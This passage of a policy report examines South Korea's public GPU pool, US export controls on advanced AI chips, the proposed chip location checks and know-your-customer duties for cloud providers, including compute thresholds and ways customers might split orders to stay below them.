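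Spending figures can also overstate progress. By the end of August, the ministry counted 79.8 per cent of the money for the 2026 purchase as spent. By 8 October, only 2,608 of the 9,704 GPUs (26.9 per cent) had arrived, and Samsung SDS had received none. The providers had received 1.04 trillion won in advance, and NIPA still held another 622 billion won that was counted as spent.

Choi wants the government to publish separate figures for GPUs under contract, delivered and running, as well as how many it has taken back, why, and how long it was before the next recipient started work. Without these figures, parliament will not be able to tell whether the 20 per cent rule improves use.

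### Whether South Korea has too many GPUs

In February 2026, before the main supply began, the Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association (KOSA) warned that chips could sit idle. In a report summarised in Venture Square's *KOSA, ‘공공부문 GPU 활용 전략 보고서’ 발간*, KOSA argued that real demand was too small for the infrastructure the government planned. GPUs last only three to five years, so any that aren't busy from the start could end up being a waste of money.

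Demand in the first round seems to contradict this, since applicants asked for about three times as many GPUs as they received. Ha Jeong-woo, the permanent deputy chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, also called the GPU supply the past year's most effective achievement. Money Today (2026) quotes him as saying that start-up founders who had struggled with prices and shortages were "now extremely pleased".

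Requests for nearly free GPUs are weak evidence of demand, because an organisation may request them without having the data, staff and code to keep them busy. KOSA was right to worry about this, and a usage rate of 52 per cent after half a year gives its warning some support. That rate doesn't mean the government should have bought half as many GPUs, because even a well-run pool has idle time and many projects were still getting started.

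The price of GPUs outside the subsidised pool remains a problem for AI companies. They told 메트로신문 that the cost of using GPUs and ease of access mattered more than how many the government bought (*GPU 1만장 시대 열리지만…AI 기업들 "비용 부담은 여전"*, 2026). A company can't run its finished service on the subsidised chips, so it has to pay the market price as soon as it has customers.

KOSA's remedies partly reflect its members' interests. It wants the government to be the industry's first customer, to require public bodies to adopt Korean AI, and to spend more of its budget on software and data. That would increase GPU use, but it would also increase software companies' sales whether or not the public needed their products.

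KOSA's proposal for longer support is more convincing. It would let successful companies keep their research environment for up to three years, in a two-year stage followed by a one-year stage, so they would avoid a new slow start every January. But a company might hold on to chips after its best work is done, so long allocations would need usage checks even more than short ones.

KOSA and Kim also want Korean neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed specifically for AI, to take over more inference. This would free few GPUs in the national pool, because its rules already ban commercial inference. It would also take time. Of the 201 NPUs that a separate state programme allocated in 2025, only 26 had got as far as running a service, according to 남 and 한.

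### Unused capacity in India

A low usage rate would be a sign of weak take-up in India, whereas an idle GPU in the Korean pool usually already has a recipient. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports that users of the IndiaAI portal pay around 65 rupees per GPU-hour. If nobody books a GPU, the private operator that supplies it may be able to sell its time elsewhere.

Suppose an Indian researcher asks for eight GPUs for 30 days, which is enough to need the committee's approval. If approval and payment take 30 days and the researcher then keeps the GPUs busy for the next 30, the GPUs have been in use for half of the 60 days, even though the researcher wasted nothing. South Korea's measure would give 100 per cent for the same project because it starts when a recipient gets the GPUs.

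Takshashila suspects slow approvals hold back take-up, and Singh's interviews suggest there are also supply-side causes. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said much of the available hardware is better suited to inference than to training the largest models. He also pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, India's AI supercomputer. A penalty for underuse would not solve either problem. Other interviewees mentioned shortages of good data and experienced staff, which could leave GPUs idle after approval, as in South Korea.

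India also limits waste through short leases. Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, told Singh that the seven-day cap on leases is a real risk for companies adapting a model, because a run may need longer. But the cap also frees idle GPUs without a warning or a committee. A recipient that left 16 GPUs unused for a full lease would waste 2,688 GPU-hours, compared with nearly 40,000 in the Daejeon company's four months. At 65 rupees an hour, it would also pay about 175,000 rupees, whereas a Korean university would pay nothing for the same chips.

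## Export controls after the chips are sold

The South Korean government can cut off a recipient because the chips stay with a provider that works for the programme. The US government tries to control who uses advanced chips long after a foreign company has bought and installed them in its own building. It uses export controls, which are laws that require permission (a licence) to send specified goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for AI chips and issues the licences.

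Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's GPUs, but US law covers the chips because their design and production use American technology. A GPU shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in Seoul is subject to US rules even if it never enters the United States.

### Which sales need a licence

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

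1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

In 2023 BIS set its main threshold for data-centre chips at a total processing performance of 4,800. Every model in the Korean pool is far above that, and a B200 reaches about 36,000. Whether chips this fast need a licence depends on where they are going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with them.

BIS changed or clarified the rules three times in 2026. In January it relaxed its policy on China. It had presumed it would refuse any application to sell controlled chips there, but under a rule in the Federal Register (2026) it now reviews applications for the H200 and similar or slower chips case by case. It still presumes it will refuse applications for faster chips.

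In June the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that its older controls on advanced chips still apply to Chinese companies abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A buyer anywhere in the world needs a licence if its headquarters are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A buyer whose ultimate parent company is based there also needs one (Holland & Knight, 2026). Exporters had been unsure whether these controls had lapsed along with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which had absorbed them. BIS announced the framework, a worldwide licensing scheme, in its last days under President Biden and never enforced it.

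The largest change took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the unused worldwide scheme and added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, where chips are passed on to a country or user that couldn't legally buy them. The rule also covers data centres that provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies.

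| Sale | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200s from the US to a civilian buyer in China | Licence, case by case |
| B200s to any buyer in China | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| H200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in South Korea | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| B200s to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence, since November |
| B200s to an American company's data centre in Malaysia | No licence if the exporter reports the sale |
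| B200s to a Korean company in South Korea | No licence, unless the data centre serves Chinese companies on a large scale |

The first and third rows show that a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a building in China than for one in Seoul, even though the United States would find it much easier to send an inspector to Seoul.

Congress may soon turn the policy in the second row into a ban. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the AI Overwatch Act would stop companies selling chips of the B200's generation to China for at least 18 months. The act is one of three chip bills in the annual defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that both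 chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

### What a licence can require

The January rule shows how many conditions BIS can attach to a sale. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal, the exporter has to show that the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 and the B200 about 8,000. The B200 also exceeds the TPP limit. The total computing power of the chips of that model that the exporter sells to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment.

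Those conditions are fairly easy to check, because the chips are still in the United States. The ones that matter after delivery depend on the buyer:

- It may not use the chips for military or weapons work or let banned parties use them remotely.
- It must have procedures for checking its own customers, which the exporter describes to BIS.
- It must tell the exporter about any intended remote users from eight listed places, including China, Russia and Iran.
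- If it rents the chips out, neither it nor its customers may pass on the parameters of a model trained on them to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

The last condition is probably the hardest to enforce, because it applies to the model instead of the chip. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, and somebody could copy it over a one-gigabit connection in under two minutes. An inspector who counted the chips would find nothing wrong, because they would still be in the right building with the right owner.

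The exporter certifies all this, though it may know only what the buyer has told it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes the certification as a new legal risk for exporters. BIS plans to routinely check the certifications, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year, which is few enough for officials to read properly.

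### When a chip changes hands

A second-hand sale can need an American licence even if neither the buyer nor the seller is American. US law covers re-exports from one foreign country to another, as well as transfers to a new user or a new use within the same country. If a cloud company in Seoul sold an old B200 server to a company in Kuala Lumpur, it would need a licence. It would also need one to sell the server to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Seoul.

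Many American export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. The November rule on data centres has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so it still applies to chips built into a Korean server.

The same rule can apply to a chip that never moves. A data centre may import GPUs for a permitted use and later start renting them to Chinese companies. If the computing it provides to them goes above a TPP of 12 million, that change of use can require a licence, even for an owner who had no part in the original sale. The threshold is equivalent to about 333 B200s:

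12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the number could change.

The data-centre control applies when a seller has "knowledge" of the banned use. Under export law, that includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and a seller can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. But a reseller three sales down the line may know very little about where the servers will end up, and each extra sale makes it harder to prove that anyone knew.

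### Records and inspections

Companies must keep their export records for five years, roughly the working life of a GPU. An investigator can learn from these records who bought a chip and what the buyer promised, but not where the chip is now.

BIS can carry out an end-use check, in which an American official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and how they are being used. The official can compare serial numbers with the sales records. At a large site, checking a random sample of machines can be enough. For example, NHN Cloud's 7,656 B200s fill 957 servers. If 5 per cent of those servers were missing, an inspector who picked 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of noticing, but the chance would be less than half if only ten were missing.

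An inspection visit works only if the owner can't prepare for it. With two weeks' notice, a dishonest buyer could borrow servers from somewhere else. Inspectors also can't tell from a visit what happens the day after, and they have to work in another country, whose government may not welcome them. KAIT, by contrast, can monitor the Korean pool in real time from an office.

The November rule requires BIS to check buyers in five more countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned whether BIS has the capacity to enforce it. That doubt is reasonable, because the rule gives BIS more sales to approve and more data centres to monitor, and visiting a data centre in Jakarta takes an official much longer than reading an application.

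The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also tried approving buyers in advance. Its October 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, allowed data centres in certain countries to apply to become trusted users. Exporters could then supply them without applying for a licence each time. BIS modelled this programme on an older one, in which trusted companies agree to let American officials visit.

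Approval in advance suits a company that will buy chips for many years, because the company would lose a lot if BIS withdrew the approval. Advance approval could save months of paperwork in Malaysia, where a local data centre now needs a licence for every purchase. It does nothing about a company set up for a single purchase, since such a company would never apply.

### Known diversion

*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded after an 11-hour interview with congressional investigators that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. He said Nvidia hadn't known. A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it.

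The questions centred on Megaspeed, a former Nvidia customer that features in a Singapore investigation into chip diversion. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the company or why it had stopped selling to it. This is the Republican majority's account of a closed interview. Few chief executives know such sales figures by heart, but Nvidia's records should at least show how many chips it sold to Megaspeed.

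House Democrats want government records to see whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth 2.5 billion dollars to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing the American broadcaster NBC. If all of that money had been spent on eight-GPU servers at 400,000 dollars each, it would have bought 50,000 GPUs, three times what South Korea plans to distribute in 2027.

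Prosecutions can't show how much diversion there is in total, because they include only detected cases. More prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing. A reliable estimate would need a count of chips at their approved destinations, which the tracking proposals are meant to provide.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills in the defence package, was introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have gone somewhere they shouldn't. The options include inspections, companies' statements about where their chips are, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose between them. Because a dishonest company could lie about where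 its chips are, the law's effectiveness will depend largely on that choice.

The third option can work by measuring delay. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. They have to go there and back, so each millisecond puts the chip at most 100 kilometres away:

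Maximum distance in km = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Busan checks a GPU that should be in Daejeon, about 200 kilometres away. The fastest possible reply would take 2 milliseconds. In practice, cables bend and network equipment adds a delay, so the reply takes 3 milliseconds. The GPU must then be within 300 kilometres of Busan. That range covers much of South Korea and some of western Japan, but no part of China or North Korea. From the nearest point in China, a reply would take at least 6 milliseconds.

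The check can prove that a chip is near the trusted server but not that it is far away. A reply after 9 milliseconds might come from China or from Daejeon over a busy network, so the server would repeat the test and use the fastest reply. Accuracy depends on how close the server is and how direct the cables are. The check would rarely be accurate enough to identify a building, but it only has to distinguish Daejeon from Shenzhen, which is over 2,000 kilometres from Busan.

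A smuggler can't pass the timing check by relaying the message through a computer in Busan, because the real chip still has to sign it and the detour takes time. The smuggler could succeed by extracting the chip's secret key and leaving a copy in Busan, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key.

A more common problem is a chip that doesn't respond. It may be in China, but it may also be switched off, under repair or behind a firewall. If one in a thousand of the 16,832 GPUs that South Korea plans to distribute in 2027 failed to respond on a given day, somebody would have to look into about 17 cases, nearly all of them innocent. It would be sensible to wait a few days and then ask for a photograph or a visit. Switching off a working data centre because one chip didn't respond would be reckless.

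The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course meet them, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. "Untested" is a fair criticism of a system for hundreds of thousands of chips, but "infeasible" is hard to believe, because signing a number and timing the reply are routine in computer security.

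Chip makers also fear losing sales. Three companies that develop location technology replied in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and open new markets, Sputnik reported. The companies acknowledged in the letter that they would profit from the law, but their argument is still plausible for a country such as Malaysia, where BIS now has to decide whether to trust each buyer.

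Huang objects to limits on chip sales more generally. According to Techkoll, he argues that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it keeps depending on American technology. Location checks don't conflict with that aim and might make it easier to sell older chips with conditions attached.

China, the target of the three bills, denounced them in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A friendly importer might have a better objection, that a foreign company would have a permanent channel into chips the importer's ministries use for weather forecasts or defence. The check needs to carry only a random number and a signature, with no data about the work, but the importer would have to take that on trust unless independent engineers could inspect the software. It would also want a guarantee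 that nobody could use the same channel to switch the chips off.

Other critics consider the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could anticipate, instead of random ones. She also considered the deadlines too long. She writes as a layperson, but her objection to periodic inspections is sound, since announced end-use checks are weak for the same reason.

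That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement, using only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. If Congress kept those terms and passed the bill in December 2026, chips might not need the feature until December 2027. The requirement would cover chips exported or transferred after that, so the thousands already installed in South Korea would not need it as long as they stayed with the same user.

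### After a breach

BIS can't switch off a chip in another country. What it can do is punish people and companies, and refuse to supply them again.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to 1 million dollars for each deliberate breach. The maximum civil fine is about 300,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. On a deal worth 2.5 billion dollars, it would be 5 billion. A fine that large matters a lot to a manufacturer with American bank accounts, but a middleman in a country that won't extradite him may never pay it.

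American officials can seize chips that pass through a US port, and a cooperative foreign government can seize chips on its own territory. Once the chips are in China, seizure is unlikely. American law also prohibits buying, using or servicing a chip that you know was exported illegally. This makes repairs and support harder to get, but it doesn't stop the chip from working.

BIS therefore relies heavily on buyers wanting more chips. Under the November rule, data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with computing above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. It has announced that it may impose import restrictions or new chip licence requirements on whole countries that tolerate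 evasion.

This threat works best against companies with the most to lose. A cloud provider that needs new GPUs every year will work to stay on good terms with BIS, but the threat won't deter a company set up to make one purchase and then close.

KAIT can have the provider suspend a recipient's access immediately and leave disputes over penalties until later, whereas an American investigator may need a year to prepare a case while the chips keep running. A thousand diverted GPUs running continuously for that year would provide 8.76 million GPU-hours. That is more than twice what all the recipients in the Korean pool used in September, if the reported usage rate is an average.

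### American conditions on South Korea's public GPUs

The South Korean state owns its GPUs, but American export controls on resale, transfer and use still apply to them, as they would to anyone else's.

Lending GPUs to the company in Daejeon doesn't raise an export control problem, because South Korea isn't on the lists of restricted countries, the company is Korean, and the chips stay in the provider's building. BIS has also long taken the view that providing computing over a network is not in itself an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

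The November rule narrows that exception and could affect South Korea, depending on which companies receive the chips. If three Korean subsidiaries of Chinese groups each received the maximum of 128 B200s in the same data centre, they would together have 384, above the threshold of about 333. KAIT should therefore ask every large applicant to name its ultimate parent company, which a check for tax default won't reveal.

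The provider's other customers are more likely to cause trouble, because it can use the GPUs it keeps for itself commercially. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts all the computing that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to Chinese companies. It also applies to any new chips whose seller knows they are going to such a site.

If one of the providers rented 400 of its own B200s to a Chinese company, Nvidia's next delivery to that building might need a licence, including for the GPUs that the Korean government had paid for. The government plans another large purchase in 2027, so it has good reason to limit such rentals in its contracts. Alternatively, the provider could serve its Chinese customers from a separate site, as long as it didn't link the two sites.

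The rules would also affect any plan to move or sell the chips. Before transferring GPUs to the national AI computing centre, officials would have to check who ultimately controls the joint company that will run it. Once the H200s are too old for the pool, a buyer in Malaysia might offer the best price, but the sale would need permission from the US government.

The US Commerce Secretary can, after consulting other officials, add countries to the five in the November rule. If South Korea were added, Korean cloud companies would need a licence for each new shipment, and recipients could wait months longer for their GPUs. If India were added, recipients there could face similar delays, and each private operator that supplies the country's portal would have to apply for its own licences because the operators buy their own chips.

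If a recipient puts the pool in breach of American rules, the Korean system lets the provider close the recipient's access the same day and bring the data centre back below the threshold, which BIS could not do from Washington. The April guide links immediate suspension to misuse, so KAIT would have a stronger basis for suspending access if it wrote the export conditions into each recipient's agreement.

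## Customer checks by cloud providers

A company in Shenzhen that can't get a licence to buy B200s may still be able to rent them from a cloud provider in another country. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to close this gap. They require a provider to identify its customers and act on signs of risk, as banks have long had to do to prevent money laundering.

### Why renting a chip isn't exporting it

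Export controls apply mainly to goods and technology that cross a border or change hands. In January 2009 BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also allowed foreigners to use software on an American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

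This makes sense as a way to stop someone from taking a chip apart or putting it in a missile, but much less sense as a way to stop someone from training a model, which a remote customer can do as well as an owner. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between remote use and physical possession. But it matters to a government that a provider can cut off a tenant, whereas nobody can easily cut off an owner.

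### Where the idea came from

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that the US government should make cloud providers check customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. They based the proposal on providers' ability to limit how much one customer rents and suspend access at any time, whereas a ban on chip sales applies to everyone in a country, including its hospitals and universities. They wanted the government to set the size threshold with industry, revise it as the technology changed, and tell providers which records to keep and which customers to report.

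Heim and colleagues widened this into a general theory of what providers could do for a regulator. They gave providers four roles:

- **Securer:** protect models and data from thieves, for example by preventing a rival from stealing a model's parameters.
- **Record keeper:** keep basic information about who used how much computing power.
- **Verifier:** check customers' identities and some of their activities, such as whether a training run is above a legal threshold.
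- **Enforcer:** restrict or end access for customers who break the rules.

Cloud providers have been compared to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them. The comparison works well for checking who customers are but less well for checking what they plan to do with the GPUs, because an airline can search a bag, whereas a provider usually can't inspect a customer's code and data.

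Some of the largest cloud providers also develop AI. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted the rules to cover computing that a company supplies to its own researchers, because a developer could otherwise avoid the checks by owning its data centres. But a company that checks itself has little reason to report problems, so a regulator would need another source of evidence about these firms.

### Checking one customer

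Suppose a company that registered in Singapore two months ago asks a provider near Seoul to rent it 400 B200s for six months. The deal would be worth between 19 and 38 billion won at the market price implied by the Korean programme's fees, so the provider would want to accept it.

A cloud provider first checks who the customer is. It collects the company's registration, address and contact details, finds out where the money comes from, and confirms that the person signing has the authority to sign. It then compares the names with official lists such as the Entity List. A new company will pass this last check easily because nobody has had time to list it.

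Ownership is harder to check. The Singapore company belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, so the provider asks for a chart of every owner, with supporting documents. The chart shows that the ultimate owner is a group headquartered in Shenzhen. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, the tenant therefore counts as a Chinese company, wherever it is registered.

An ownership threshold wouldn't always reveal foreign control. The US proposal of January 2024 defined a beneficial owner as someone with substantial control of the company or at least 25 per cent of it. Five investors from Shenzhen with 20 per cent each would all fall below that threshold, so the provider would also have to ask whether they acted together. The November rule uses the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters instead. This avoids calculating ownership shares, but it gives a company a reason to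 move its official head office and leave its engineers where they are.

The provider next asks what the GPUs are for. The answer can decide whether the deal needs a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. A large recommender and a language model can run on the same chips, so a dishonest customer could avoid the licence requirement by claiming the GPUs are for a recommender.

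The provider can at least check whether the customer's answer fits the order. At 40 per cent efficiency, 400 B200s do about 3 × 10^22 operations a day. If the customer describes a recommender that needs 3 × 10^22 operations in total, its six-month order is for about one day's work. Repeated retraining on new data, for example, might explain the difference, but the provider should get the explanation before signing.

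Other risk signs include payment by an unrelated company, a refusal to name the people who will log in, and connections from a country the customer never mentioned. Most customers who show one of these signs are innocent. Suppose 5 of a provider's 1,000 customers are fronts for somebody else, and 80 per cent of fronts and 5 per cent of honest customers show a sign. The provider will then flag 4 fronts and about 50 honest customers. It should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, because refusing all 54 would turn away many honest customers and still miss one front.

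If the provider accepts the customer, it keeps the documents, the log of connections and the number of GPU-hours used. These records let an investigator connect a chip to a person months later. They also help the provider notice changes in the customer. Because a customer's owner can change during a long contract, the provider has to repeat the ownership check.

A provider that finds a suspicious case then needs to report it to a government. Banks file such reports confidentially so that the customer doesn't have time to move the money, and a cloud provider would need similar secrecy. But the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prevents American providers from volunteering customers' records to the government.

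The provider's last option is to refuse the customer or suspend access. Refusal is better, because suspension stops further training but can't recover a model that the customer has already downloaded. But a provider that refuses a customer loses the whole contract, so it won't look hard for reasons to refuse unless the law makes carelessly accepting a customer more expensive.

### Attempts to make the checks compulsory

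The US government first took an interest in cloud customers because hackers were renting servers in the United States to attack American targets. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for foreign customers in January 2021, and President Biden's order on AI added a reporting duty in October 2023. BIS combined the two in its January 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to identify all their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer who was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

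In January 2025, Trump revoked the order on AI, one of the two orders the proposal was based on. The 2021 order, from his first term, stayed in force after he returned to office, but BIS doesn't appear to have turned the proposal into a final rule.

BIS also tried to reach providers through controls on models. Its worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 covered the parameters of some advanced models. If a customer trained one and sent it abroad without permission, the provider could have been guilty of helping to break the law. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), providers were supposed to ask such customers whether they intended to export the model. Morrison Foerster noted that the control on parameters ended in November 2026, along with most of the unused scheme.

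Guidance from May 2025 was narrower. BIS warned that training a model for a Chinese company could require a licence if the provider knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also listed warning signs, such as a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it is buying. Careful providers could use this guidance to check customers, but a provider that asked no questions would rarely "know" what a model was for.

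Two rules from 2026 require customer checks. The January rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers of H200s to carry out "rigorous" checks on their customers. BIS is relying on companies in China to screen people for the US government, and it has few ways to see whether they do.

The November rule covers data centres outside the United States. It requires "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in an embargoed country indirectly owns or controls a customer (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on shipping.

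It does this through licences for the chips and does not treat the rental itself as an export, so a provider checks its customers partly to protect its next delivery of GPUs. Providers that relied on the 2009 opinion may also have to worry about earlier rentals, because BIS made statements about the legality of those rentals, though Morrison Foerster considers the statements open to challenge.

The same design leaves out data centres in the United States, where customers abroad can use chips remotely without anyone exporting them. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that these data centres provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, probably accounts for most of this, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200)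 by the end of 2026. That number is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to 200,000. Some of the rentals may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance now owns only 19.9 per cent, rather than Chinese AI labs.

Congress has considered closing this gap by law. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence when a foreigner uses a controlled chip over a network, wherever the chip is. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval. BIS didn't need the act for its November rule, which, according to Johnson, is based on the 2018 export control law.

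A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Two members of the House, one from each party, introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would help providers that want to report a customer, but it would do nothing about those that choose not to look for misuse.

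In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that was much closer to what Egan and Heim had in mind. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, including American ones, who rented enough capacity to train one of the largest models, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission if its general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train. Such a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The cloud provider has no duty to tell the Commission about the training run, so a developer that doesn't report it may go unnoticed.

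### What a size threshold would catch

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. Biden's order used 10^26 operations as its main interim threshold for AI models. Nvidia's published speed for a B200 is about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. (Its brochures often give a figure twice as high, which holds only when half of the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern.) A good training run can reasonably be expected to reach about 40 per cent of the lower figure.

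An ordinary applicant in South Korea can receive at most 128 B200s:

128 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.15 × 10^17 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (1.15 × 10^17) ≈ 868 million seconds, or about 27 years

The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of GPUs.

| B200s | Who might have them | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | A small company with the minimum Korean allocation | 22 years | 220 years |
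| 128 | A Korean applicant with the maximum | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| 333 | Chinese customers at the November rule's limit | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 7,848 | All recipients in the Korean pool in September 2026 | 16 days | 164 days |
| 60,000 | ByteDance in the United States, if the estimate is right | 2 days | 3 weeks |

No single Korean recipient could come close to 10^26 operations before its allocation ended. Even if 128 B200s ran at their full published speed from May to December, they would do only about 6 × 10^24 operations. The provider can calculate this from the contract on the first day, without telemetry.

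All 7,848 B200s together could in theory reach the threshold in 164 days, but they belong to different projects and are in more than one company's data centres. Even then, Biden's order wouldn't have required a provider to report the run, because its interim test for foreign cloud customers also required a cluster in a single data centre with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. That would take more than 44,000 B200s at 16-bit speed.

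The November rule has a much lower threshold because it counts capacity instead of the size of a finished training run. A data centre can reach the threshold on the day it connects its 334th B200 to Chinese customers, years before those customers could complete 10^26 operations. This makes sense for export controls, because BIS wants to know who is using the chips before those users finish training the model.

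The two measures also treat number formats differently. A B200 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a customer who trains in 8 bits could reach 10^26 operations in half the time without renting another chip. Total processing performance comes out the same either way:

2,250 × 16 = 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

A limit on operations is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do. It is less reliable still when a customer adapts a powerful model that someone else has published, which may take a tiny fraction of the original computation. Running a finished model for a cyberattack can take even less. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to need regular revision, but revision can't solve this problem, because a threshold low enough to cover every harmful adaptation would also cover thousands of ordinary customers.

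It makes more sense to run different checks at different points. A provider can check identity when a customer opens an account for GPUs, ownership when the customer wants more than a few servers, and the training plan when the order is large enough to train an advanced model. The first two checks come early because a sanctioned buyer is a problem even at 16 GPUs, which is far too few for the size of the training run to matter.

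### Objections to customer checks

A customer can try to avoid a size threshold by splitting the order. Ten companies that rent 40 B200s each will look small, even if they all work for the same person. This is risky within one data centre, because the provider may see the same payer, the same login addresses or heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated customers. The ten accounts also count towards one total under the November rule if the provider learns who owns them.

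The customer has a better chance of staying below the limit by splitting the order between data centres. If five unconnected sites each rented out 300 B200s to Chinese companies, each site's total processing performance would be 10.8 million, which is below the limit, but together they would supply 1,500 chips. Training one model across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange results over slower connections, but developers have methods that need fewer exchanges.

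BIS treats sites as one if their network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether BIS would do so if the customer, rather than the provider, connects the sites. Morrison Foerster lists how BIS adds up capacity among the main points for companies to raise in the comment period. A government that received short ownership reports from all five providers could notice the pattern, which no single provider could see.

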